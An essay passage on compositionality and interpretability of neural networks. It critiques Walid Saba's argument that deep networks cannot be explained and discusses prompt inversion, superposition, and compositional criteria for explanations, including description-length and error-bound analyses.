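Trained networks often do badly on new combinations in tests like COGS, which is puzzling if they have constituents. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional codes only for combinations they have encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns one vector for each word. In a famous example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table and doesn't compute one word's vector from those of other words, so if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would not be in the right place.

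A complete and orderly set of codes could come from a general rule or from separate practice with each combination. The withheld-pair test doesn't rule out separate practice, because McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from the equation but not from the networks' own training. The test shows that a network encodes "C in third place" in the way its other codes predict, but not that it would have done so if C had never been in third place during its training. Whether it would have is closer to the question Fodor and Pylyshyn asked about minds.

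A network could also encode a new combination correctly and then fail to use it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared codes and behaviour in twelve models from the LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma2 families. They used three tests:

- **Adding an adjective.** Someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
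- **Moving to a broader category.** A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- **Misleading compounds.** A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

Scores varied widely. On the first test, LLaMA-2 scored 78 out of 100 before it was tuned to follow instructions and 18 afterwards. On the third, scores ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. But in the first two tests, linear probes on the hidden vectors did better than chance for all the models. In the third, a comparison of word vectors did the same. These results changed little with model size or tuning. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't consistently use it in their answers.

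Part of this gap may exist because some models gave the same answer to every question. On the second test, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. With the measure that Dhar and colleagues used, a model gets this score if it always gives the same answer and the two possible answers are equally common. On the first test, three models from different families all scored 78.49, which also looks like the result of a constant answer. These models may have failed to engage with the question as it was posed, rather than reasoned badly about adjectives. They are also old and small compared with today's best models.

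The probes are also weak evidence of composition. A probe trained on labelled examples might learn that "alleged" usually blocks the inference and "new" usually doesn't. That requires information about the adjective but not about how it combines with the noun. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no interventions and so can't say whether the models use the information the probes detected.

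To find out why a network fails on new combinations, researchers could withhold a pair, such as "hedgehog" as an object, from its training and then fit the equation to its other hidden vectors. If the hidden vector for "the girl saw the hedgehog" were far from the prediction, the network would lack a general way of forming such vectors. If the vector were close to the prediction but the answer were still wrong, the fault would lie in the layers that process it.

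## The argument that neural networks cannot be explained

Researchers have recovered some structure from hidden vectors, but Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, argues that nobody will ever explain a network's decisions this way. His argument, in a blog post for the magazine Communications of the ACM, has three premises:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality.
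3. Composition in deep neural networks is irreversible.

He concludes that deep networks, which have several layers between input and output, can't be explained.

Composition is invertible if we can get the parts back from the whole. Saba needs this condition because he thinks of explanation as "inference in reverse", in which we justify a decision by retracing the steps that led to it. In a symbolic system, he says, we can retrace those steps because each expression shows how its parts fit together. A network combines numbers into new numbers, and we can't get the old ones back. He credits premise 1 to a paper by Kieran Browne and Ben Swift, and premises 2 and 3 to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

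The argument is valid if "semantics" and "compositionality" mean the same thing throughout, but it is doubtful that they do.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, discuss counterfactual explanations, which a team led by Sandra Wachter had proposed as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, the explanation might be that the bank would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000.

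To find such a change, a program looks for the input x′ that is closest to the real input x and produces the desired output y′:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where f is the network and d measures distance. Browne and Swift point out that researchers had been solving this problem since 2014 for another purpose, which was to create adversarial examples. These are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network confidently give the wrong answer. Suppose a network's score for "car" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If we change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, although the picture looks the same.

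Browne and Swift call the two methods "formally equivalent", so they ask why one seems to explain a decision and the other makes it more puzzling. Wachter's team suggested that adversarial examples make tiny changes to many inputs, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. But changing a single pixel can often fool an image classifier, and that change explains nothing either. The team also suggested that adversarial images are not possible images of the world. Browne and Swift reply that people make artificial images all the time, and that some adversarial images still fool networks after someone prints and photographs them.

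Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the inputs stand for. The applicant knows what income is and can judge whether the bank should have considered it. But nobody learns from the redness of one pixel why a network classified an image as a building. They therefore write that "there can be no explanation without semantics". In their sense, a hidden unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably correlates with whiskers, a definition that doesn't involve composition.

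Finding a counterfactual explanation doesn't require knowing what any hidden unit does. Saba considers this a defect because the explanation doesn't tell us how the algorithm works. Browne and Swift consider it a strength because people also explain things selectively. Whether it is a defect or a strength depends on who is asking. A loan applicant needs to know what to change, while an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general will need more than one counterfactual.

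### What Browne and Swift hoped for

Browne and Swift hoped that researchers would find out what the hidden units stand for in networks that take in pixels, and then state counterfactuals in those terms. In their made-up example, a network labels a picture "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have labelled the picture "car".

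They thought that researchers had to find such meanings or "concede defeat", and the evidence they cited was mixed. One unit responded to many kinds of sports ball, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers have kept looking, and *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) reviews ways of matching a network's internal structure to human concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* reports that people can use descriptions of what neurons encode to make copy-and-paste adversarial images that affect the model in predictable ways. These images support the explanations, because someone who knows why a network classifies an image as a car should also know how to make it misclassify other images as cars.

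Saba prefers to concede that neural networks cannot be explained. But Browne and Swift say that existing methods can explain a deep network if its inputs are already meaningful. The bank's network satisfies premise 1 as they intended it, even if nobody knows what its hidden units do. Saba needs a stronger premise than theirs to rule out every explanation of a deep network.

### How a neuron reaches 0.87

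Saba argues that the hubcap example would fail even if we knew what the neuron stood for. He supposes that neuron 41435 has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂, and uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. An activation of 0.87 then means that

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0.87

Saba gives a table of values that satisfy this equation and notes that there are infinitely many. For instance, weights of 0.5 and 0.37 work with inputs of 1 and 1, and weights of 0.3 and 0.9 work with inputs of 0.5 and 0.8. He calls the decomposition "undecidable", by which he means that the equation has too many solutions. Computer scientists use that word for problems that no algorithm can solve in every case.

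But in a trained model the weights are fixed, and anyone with access to the model can read them. Suppose they are 0.3 and 0.9. Infinitely many pairs of inputs would still give 0.87, such as 2 and 0.3, but we can run the network and record the pair the neuron received. If the inputs were 0.5 and 0.8, the first contributed 0.15 to the activation and the second 0.72. The computer had all these numbers when it calculated 0.87, so nobody needs to infer them from the result.

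Even without a record, a layer usually has more than one neuron. Suppose a second neuron receives the same inputs with weights of 0.6 and −0.2, and its activation is 0.14. We now have two equations:

0.3x₁ + 0.9x₂ = 0.87

0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂ = 0.14

The only solution is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8. Two numbers can therefore determine x₁ and x₂ uniquely, even though one number cannot. Similarly, unbinding recovers every filler from a tensor product if the role vectors are linearly independent. Saba extends his claim from single numbers to vectors without considering such cases.

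He is right that networks can lose information. If the second neuron's activation were 0, we would know only that its weighted sum was zero or less. A layer with fewer units than the one before it may also be unable to preserve every difference between inputs. But whether a particular network loses a particular piece of information depends on its weights and its inputs.

### Recovering text from hidden vectors

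In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never give a transformer language model the same hidden vector at the last token. "Almost never" means with probability zero, if the weights start at random values and ordinary training follows. For any two prompts, the weights that would make their vectors exactly equal form a vanishingly thin set, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights will miss this set, and the proof shows that training doesn't move them into it. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two with the same vector.

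They also recovered the prompts. Their algorithm needs the hidden vectors for every position at one layer, and it works from left to right:

1. Try a possible first token and run the model on it.
2. Compare the result with the recorded vector for the first position, and try other tokens until one matches.
3. Keep that token, and find the second token in the same way.
4. Continue to the end of the text.

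On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, the algorithm recovered every token from the hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. This took 28 seconds on average because the algorithm used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first. Trying them in random order took about 65 minutes. In principle the last vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accepts their result for GPT-2 and treats recovery as a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute.

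The theorem doesn't cover every deep network, because it assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU function in Saba's example. It is still a counterexample to the general claim that networks can't preserve their inputs. In another post, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (Communications of the ACM), Saba says that once a network has distributed its input over many small features, "the original components are lost". But models that meet the theorem's conditions don't lose the words of a prompt.

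However, we can recover the words of a sentence even from a code that has no constituents, so a code can be invertible without being compositional in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. If we gave every English sentence its own random vector, we could recover each sentence from its vector by looking it up in a list, but the vectors for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" would have nothing in common.

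### Meanings that we can't take apart

Conversely, a semantics can be compositional without being invertible. Frege held that a sentence refers to its truth value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "Caesar conquered Gaul" refers to the true, and we can calculate this from what "Caesar", "conquered" and "Gaul" refer to. But every other true sentence also refers to the true, so we cannot recover Caesar from it. This part of Frege's theory is clearly a semantics, so Premise 2 is false if it is about meanings.

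Philosophers call a principle like the one Saba needs reverse compositionality. It says that if two expressions have the same meaning, they must have the same structure, and their corresponding parts must have the same meanings. This would imply that "book thief" and "biblioklept" differ in meaning, because only the first is made of two words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, reverse compositionality neither follows from ordinary compositionality nor implies it. Fodor defended it in later work, including a 2001 paper with the philosopher Ernie Lepore, but some of its supporters accept it only for the language of thought. *The Myth of Reverse Compositionality* (2005) calls it a red herring in debates about theories of meaning.

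Saba cites the 1988 paper for premise 2, but the paper doesn't include that condition. Fodor and Pylyshyn require the parts and structure of a representation to determine its content, but they don't require the content to determine the parts. In their classical systems, an expression contains its parts, so we can find them regardless of what the expression means.

Saba may intend premise 2 to say that a system has semantics only if we can recover the parts of its representations, since he says that symbolic composition is invertible because we have access to the syntactic structure. This reading is more plausible, and it resembles van Gelder's requirement that functional composition include a reliable way to get the parts back. But tensor products meet this requirement, and a network can use them. So premise 2 is false if it is about meanings, and if it is about representations, premise 3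 is false of at least some networks.

### Networks that implement classical systems

Saba also cites the 1988 paper for premise 3, but Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a classical system. Their example is the VAX, a computer of the time. Its circuits form a network in which excitation spreads and elements change state at a threshold, but at the level at which it processes representations, it is a classical machine. If we examined one circuit element and asked which symbols had produced its voltage, we would get no useful answer, and we might wrongly conclude that the computer had no symbols. Saba's example has the same weakness because it considers a single neuron. He says that a group of hidden units together usually represents some feature, such as a cat's whiskers, but he later concludes that we can't get meaningful semantics from any neuron or collection of neurons.

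Fodor and Pylyshyn also note that a classical machine doesn't need explicit rules. Its symbols have to be explicit, but its program can be built into the wiring. A classical system could therefore have legible symbols while nobody knew the rules that transform them. Being classical would make such a system easier to explain, but someone would still have to work out those rules.

Saba also concludes from premise 3 that a network would in theory need infinitely many examples to learn a simple pattern like "a person likes something". But Chalmers's network learned the passive from 75 pairs of sentences and applied it to new ones. Applying a learned pattern to new sentences doesn't require running anything backwards.

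### More than one way to divide a vector

These objections don't refute all of Saba's argument. Unbinding works only if the role vectors are known. For a trained network, researchers have to guess them, and more than one guess may fit.

The earlier tensor product for "John loves the girl" is an example. Its first column is the sum of the two people's vectors and its second column is the patient's vector alone, so we could describe the code in two ways:

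| Description | First role | Second role |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and patient | The one who loves | The one who is loved |
| Everyone and patient | Everyone involved, added together | The one who is loved |

Both descriptions fit every sentence exactly, and we can translate either into the other. An intervention may not distinguish them, because replacing John with the girl as agent is the same edit under both.

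We still have reason to prefer the roles of agent and patient, because with ten names that description needs only ten filler vectors. The other description needs 55 for its first role alone, one for each pair of people, counting each person paired with themselves. It would also give us no vector for John and Mary if we had never seen a sentence about the two of them, unless we noticed that the pair's vector was a sum and went back to the first description. Requiring a description to predict new combinations therefore rules out many alternatives, so it matters that the fits to language models succeeded on pairs the researchers had withheld.

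In GPT-OSS, roles based on word order did almost as well as grammatical ones on some tasks. Browne and Swift mention a similar problem with image classifiers, where directions that combine several neurons seem to be just as meaningful as single neurons. This makes it more likely that some direction matches a given human concept, but also gives researchers infinitely many directions to search. An explanation in terms of parts therefore depends on evidence that they are the right parts, and the evidence may leave several candidates. This conclusion is much weaker than Saba's, and it applies to most scientific explanations.

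### Does explaining a decision mean running it backwards?

If explanation required working back from a conclusion to its premise, we couldn't explain classical systems either. Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine writes A whether it reads A&B or A&C, so nobody can tell from A alone which premise it had. Or suppose a bank uses an ordinary program that refuses anyone who earns less than £45,000 or owes more than £20,000. The bank can't tell from the refusal alone which condition applied, but it can check the application.

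Saba's own example of an explainable system also depends on such a record. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, he compares two imaginary robots that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has explicit rules for addition and multiplication, and the other looks for the most similar example in its training. He says only the robot with rules can explain why the answer is 21. But 21 is also 20 + 1 and 7 × 3, so this robot can't recover the original expression from the answer. It can explain the answer because it still has the expression and a record of the rules it applied.

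The same goes for the bank's network. Someone who has only the refusal letter can't work out the reason, but an analyst with the network and the application can start from the input and only needs to run the network forwards. She can rerun it with an income of £45,000, or with lower debts, and see whether the decision changes. To find out what happened inside, she can record the hidden vectors, replace one and continue the run.

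A complete record would still explain little. For a large model it would contain billions of numbers, and reading them would be about as informative as reading the weights. The analyst has to decide which numbers to mention and how to describe them. Even the £45,000 counterfactual is incomplete, because a different applicant with the same income might still be refused, and this applicant might also have got the loan by paying off a debt. To cover those cases, the analyst needs a description of how the network combines income and debt that is simpler than the network but still true of it.

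## What a compositional explanation of a model contains

There are too many possible applicants for the bank's analyst to find a description that covers them all by trying each one. Even a network that reads 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white pictures has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, a number with 237 digits, and each extra pixel doubles that number. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, uses it to argue for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks by working out what their internal parts do.

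Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmer's comments or variable names. Like a network, such a program has too many possible inputs to test, but its code is finite. The line "refuse if income is below £45,000 or debts are above £20,000" covers every possible applicant. But a reader can use that line only if they know which memory locations hold the income and the debts. Likewise, a weight means little until we know what the activations it connects represent. Olah concludes that researchers must split hidden vectors into pieces that people can understand independently.

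He considers studying only realistic inputs, but there are still far too many, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. He also considers saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. These avoid the problem by explaining the network's behaviour only near one input.

This is a good argument that we need a description much shorter than a table of inputs and outputs. But, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about levels suggests, the description may not need a part for each part of the hidden vector. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but the gas law predicts its pressure without describing any of them, because the pressure depends only on averages. Averages may also be enough to answer some questions about a network, such as how often it refuses applicants from a certain city. But the answer to a question about one applicant probably depends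 on details that averages leave out.

### Decomposability and superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) calls a representation decomposable if we can describe it in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features. The representation is also linear if each feature has its own direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Decomposability is a weaker requirement than having constituents, because Hinton's John-as-agent could count as a feature even if it had nothing in common with John-as-patient.

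A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues propose that this happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

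The geometry of the pentagon shows what this costs. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, while directions two corners apart have one of about −0.81. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and the network reads each one by taking a dot product, subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero. Numbering the corners in order, we get:

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
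|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the only feature that seems active is actually inactive. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, exactly two features will be active and not neighbours in only about 3.6% of cases, so the network may do better by accepting these errors than by dropping three features. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

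*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that splits a network's weights, rather than its hidden vectors, into simple components. It tests the method on the toy network because researchers know the correct components in advance, whereas nobody knows them for a language model. The toy network should split into one component per input feature, each containing a single column of the weight matrix.

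That makes it hard to tell how well the evidence supports the hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the research since 2022 and find no direct count showing that a layer of a trained network holds more readable features than it has dimensions. They leave open whether superposition is a true description of trained models or only a useful one. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract as many as 34 million features from a single language model, but these are not always the model's own parts. In one case, a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" was active in its place. The training objective penalizes active features, so it favors using one feature over two when both options reconstruct the hidden vector equally well.

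Some concepts also don't fit a list of separate directions. In several models, the days of the week lie on a circle within a two-dimensional space. A sparse autoencoder may represent such a shape with many features, each responding to a small part of it, and someone who reads the feature labels one by one could easily miss the circle.

A convincing label is very weak evidence that a direction in a language model's hidden vectors is a meaningful part of the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators read the sentences that scored highest on a direction and looked for a common pattern. They found one for 80% of the vectors' individual coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

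### A diagram with two sets of labels

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, propose a condition that labels should satisfy, and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add ways to tell better explanations from worse ones. Both papers use category theory, but the basic framework needs only four ingredients:

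- a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where the boxes are the model's parts and the wires carry values between them;
- a map ⟦·⟧ from each box to the computation it performs;
- a map I_S from each box to a human term, based on its place in the diagram;
- a map I_C from each computation to a human term, based on what it does.

The two ways of explaining a part must agree. For every box f that has a label,

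I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Tull and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that predicts how many bicycles people will rent, given the temperature t and the number of days d since 2011:

| Box | Computation | Human term |
|---|---|---|
| First question | d ≤ 400 | Is it within 400 days of 2011? |
| Next question after "yes" | d ≤ 100 | Is it within 100 days of 2011? |
| Next question after "no" | t ≥ 11 | Is it at least 11 degrees? |
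| Four end points | Return a fixed number | Expected rentals |

On day 600, at 15 degrees, the answers are "no" and "yes", and the tree returns the number at that end point. If someone labelled the temperature box "Is it a weekend?", the equation would fail, because the box compares a temperature with 11. We can also see from the wiring, without running the model, that temperature makes no difference on the first 400 days. In a typical neural network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so we can't use the wiring to rule out an input's influence in this way.

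The map from boxes to computations is compositional in the sense defined at the start. If box g follows box f, then

⟦g after f⟧ = ⟦g⟧ after ⟦f⟧

Tull and colleagues don't require the human terms to combine in this way, because most models that people want to explain don't come with a vocabulary that does. Under their definition, someone could label every box and still have no rule for combining the labels into an explanation of the whole model. Gauderis and colleagues say that the labels should ideally combine as well, which would make I_S compositional, like the meanings of sentences. A loan officer would need at least this compositionality to work out a new case from the labels.

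We can draw any neural network as such a diagram, with a box for each neuron. In the bank's network, the inputs have labels such as "income" and the output has the label "approve", but the boxes in between usually have none. Researchers have to supply them after training. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers that they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They divided each network into three parts:

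1. One part decides how much attention each number gets. Increasing a number by one gives it about 3.4 times as much attention.
2. Another part copies the numbers that get attention to the output.
3. A direct path from the last number to the output has almost no effect.

These labels do combine. If the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, it will return the largest number. But the labels are only approximately true of the parts, since smaller numbers also get some attention and the direct path is not quite zero.

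In larger models, a part's connections can also reveal things about it that its label leaves out. Shi and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick, from three to five similar features, the one that would steer an output in a given way. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature most. It scored 0.381 when also given the features that each candidate influenced. This result is preliminary, since it comes from ten groups of features, and the ranking was still poor, but it suggests that an explanation should include how the parts connect.

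### True labels that explain nothing

Suppose we label every box "a mathematical function". The label is correct for each box and each computation, so the two maps always agree. Gauderis and colleagues point out that such an interpretation is valid but trivial. They therefore also require that one can reconstruct each computation from its label:

d(⟦f⟧, R(I_S(f))) ≤ ε for every box f

where R turns a human term back into a computation, d measures how far apart two computations are, and ε is the error we are willing to accept. "Is it at least 11 degrees?" passes this test. "A question about temperature" fails, because it doesn't give the threshold.

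An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, but Gauderis and colleagues also want its intermediate steps to match the model's. Suppose a program multiplies 3 by 5 and 3 by 2, then adds the results. Someone who says that it adds 5 and 2, then multiplies the sum by 3, will predict the right output for any numbers but be wrong about how the program works.

Existing methods differ in how closely their parts have to match the model. Gauderis and colleagues compare five approaches, from methods that identify no parts to networks built to be readable:

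| Approach | What has to match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | There are no parts to match | How the network reaches its output |
| Labels for attention heads | The parts are the model's own | A function that several heads share |
| Transcoders, which replace one component at a time with sparse features | Each replaced component | Regularities that span several components |
| Attribution graphs, which trace influences between learned features | The output of the whole | Which of the model's own components does what |
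| Networks trained to have few nonzero weights | Nothing, since the network is new | How any existing model works |

When an explanation's parts can match the model's less closely, researchers have more freedom to find natural parts, but those parts become harder to relate to the original model. An attribution graph, for example, need not have a part for each component of the network. Requiring a good explanation to mirror the model's parts therefore involves choosing how much has to match.

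The reconstruction test has a loophole. If the label for each box is a complete list of its weights, we can reconstruct every computation perfectly. Gauderis and colleagues require labels in terms that people can understand, but neither they nor Tull and colleagues formally define which terms qualify. In practice, the list's length rules it out.

### Counting the bits

To measure length, Gauderis and colleagues use the minimum description length principle, which prefers the theory that lets us communicate the data in the fewest bits. Here the data are the model's computations:

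bits(model) = bits(explanation) + bits(corrections)

The corrections are the information needed, beyond the explanation, to recover the model. "A mathematical function" is a very short explanation that needs enormous corrections. Listing all the weights removes the need for corrections, but the list is enormous. Because researchers know the model exactly, Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation whose error is within a set limit, rather than simply minimising the combined length of the explanation and corrections.

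Nobody knows how to count the bits in a human concept, so they use an upper bound:

bits(explanation) ≤ bits(wiring) + bits(computations) + bits(I_C)

The last term measures how hard it is to translate the computations into a form humans understand. The other two depend only on the model, and researchers can reduce them by restructuring it.

Their example is an invented classifier with 64 inputs, which scores a picture for two animals and two colours. Each weight costs 8 bits, and each box or wire costs 16:

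| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| The colour part also reads the animal part's hidden vector | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate parts for animal and colour | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

In the second version, the colour part receives the animal part's hidden vector but doesn't use it. Removing the wire and its eight weights saves 16 + 8 × 8 = 80 bits and leaves the outputs unchanged. It also lets us explain, without mentioning animals, how the classifier recognises colours.

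The number of bits assigned to each box or wire can reverse the direction of the change in total bits, although Gauderis and colleagues say the exact numbers matter less than that direction. At 100 bits per box or wire, the single block would take 2,348 bits and the version with separate parts 2,500. Removing a useless wire always saves bits, but splitting a block into parts saves bits only if the wiring takes few enough bits.

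The bits needed to interpret the parts are a bigger problem. A restructured model has a shorter overall description only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation of its parts. Gauderis and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to models that are easier for people to interpret. But the guarantee depends on having such a scheme, and we would need experiments with readers to find out which structures they find easier. The hope behind the approach is what Gauderis and colleagues call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The prospect of finding short explanations that people can use largely depends on this conjecture, although the theorems don't.

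### How small errors add up

Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing every part "necessarily recovers global behaviour". This is true if the reconstructions are exact, but if they are only approximate, the errors can grow as they pass from one part to the next.

Suppose a model is a chain of n parts, and our description of each part is wrong by at most e. Suppose also that each part stretches differences by at most a factor of L, so that inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.1 × L apart. The error after k parts is at most the previous error, stretched by L, plus the new error e:

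Eₖ ≤ L × Eₖ₋₁ + e

Starting from zero and repeating this n times gives

Eₙ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply n × e. With ten parts and an error of 0.01 each, the bound depends heavily on L:

| Stretching factor L | Largest possible error after ten parts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 10.23 |

If the output is a probability, an error bound of 1.13 is uninformative, even though each part's description is accurate to within 0.01. The calculation also assumes that each description remains accurate when given the previous one's slightly wrong output. This may not hold if researchers have checked the explanation only on the model's ordinary hidden vectors.

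The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors reinforce each other at every step. Actual errors often partly cancel, but it can be hard to say why. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in the part of their networks that assigns attention, which multiplies several matrices together. The product's largest component is about 620 times the size of the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

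They also measured the cost of relying on an explanation. For each network they computed a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, using proofs of different lengths. On average, the results were:

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Divide the network into its three parts | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
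| Also use what the parts do to skip cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on combined errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Dividing the network into parts made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, which is a strong argument for decomposition. Even shorter proofs reduced the guarantee much more. The explanation, with the errors it leaves open, can't rule out a mistake in the remaining 30% of cases. This doesn't mean it is wrong in those cases, since the networks return the largest number 99.9% of the time. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better when the attention part was closer to its simplified description.

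*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. This test is very strict. An engineer can explain how a bridge carries its load without proving that the small effects she ignored could never combine to bring it down, although someone who relies on the bridge might want that proof.

For large models, researchers measure the errors instead of bounding them. An attribution graph can contain error nodes, which add back whatever the learned features fail to reproduce. The graph therefore reproduces the model's output on the prompt it describes, even if the features explain little of the computation. Shi and colleagues report that in one 18-layer model, 39% of the input's influence on the output passed through error nodes. In another study, removing error nodes from a circuit severely disrupted the circuit.

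### Models with no short decomposition

Some of what a compositional explanation leaves out may have no short explanation. Suppose a bank records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applicants. A rule must approve or refuse each of them, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so almost none of the rules has a description that short, compositional or not.

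For a particular trained network, rather than a rule picked at random, *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a limit in terms of the network's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Any explanation shorter than this must be wrong for some input. The result is close to true by definition, because a perfect explanation could itself serve as such a program. The limit can be low even for a large network. A network with a million weights might compute exactly what the bank's one-line rule does, in which case one line would explain its behaviour perfectly. An explanation shorter than the limit is also good enough in practice if it is wrong only about applicants who don't exist.

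What a model has learned about the world also limits how short its explanation can be. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) considers a model whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities as the real data. A complete and faithful explanation of this model must be at least as long as the shortest description of those probabilities. For instance, we could say in one sentence that a model answers questions about capital cities by looking them up, but a complete explanation would have to include the list of capitals. The paper adds that this simple argument doesn't show how the length of an explanation depends on performance when the model is imperfect.

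A long list isn't necessarily hard to understand, since each entry has the same form. A computation is harder to understand when many parts interact and no simpler pattern summarises them. Gauderis and colleagues are hopeful about this case because of a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into parts that each depend on only a few variables, with the number of parts growing at most polynomially with the size of the problem. But a neural network already fits this description, because it consists of additions and multiplications that take two numbers each. The theorem guarantees that the parts can be small, but not that there are few of them or that they are meaningful to us.

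The evidence from trained models is consistent with computations that are hard to describe briefly, but it doesn't establish that they exist. Even in their tiny networks, Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to verify the copying part that used little computation and avoided multiplying out its matrices. Shi and colleagues report that the researchers who developed attribution graphs for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku judged their explanations satisfactory for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and thought that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Larger sparse autoencoders leave less of the hidden vectors unexplained, but the curves that researchers have fitted to the unexplained portion level off above zero.

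Shi and colleagues warn that this remainder is an extrapolation, not a proven limit for every method. Some of it may exist because researchers look for parts of the wrong shape, as when they describe a circle with separate directions. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every function, so a failed search can't show that a model has no short explanation.

An incomplete decomposition can be enough for a particular purpose. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with a classifier that was supposed to predict people's professions, but its training examples let it rely on gender instead. The researchers found 67 features in the small language model Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier. A person reviewed them and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the classifier's worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, whereas switching off 55 random features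 made no difference. The person had to know what kind of shortcut to look for, but didn't need an explanation of the rest of the model.

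## What a person must be able to do to understand a model

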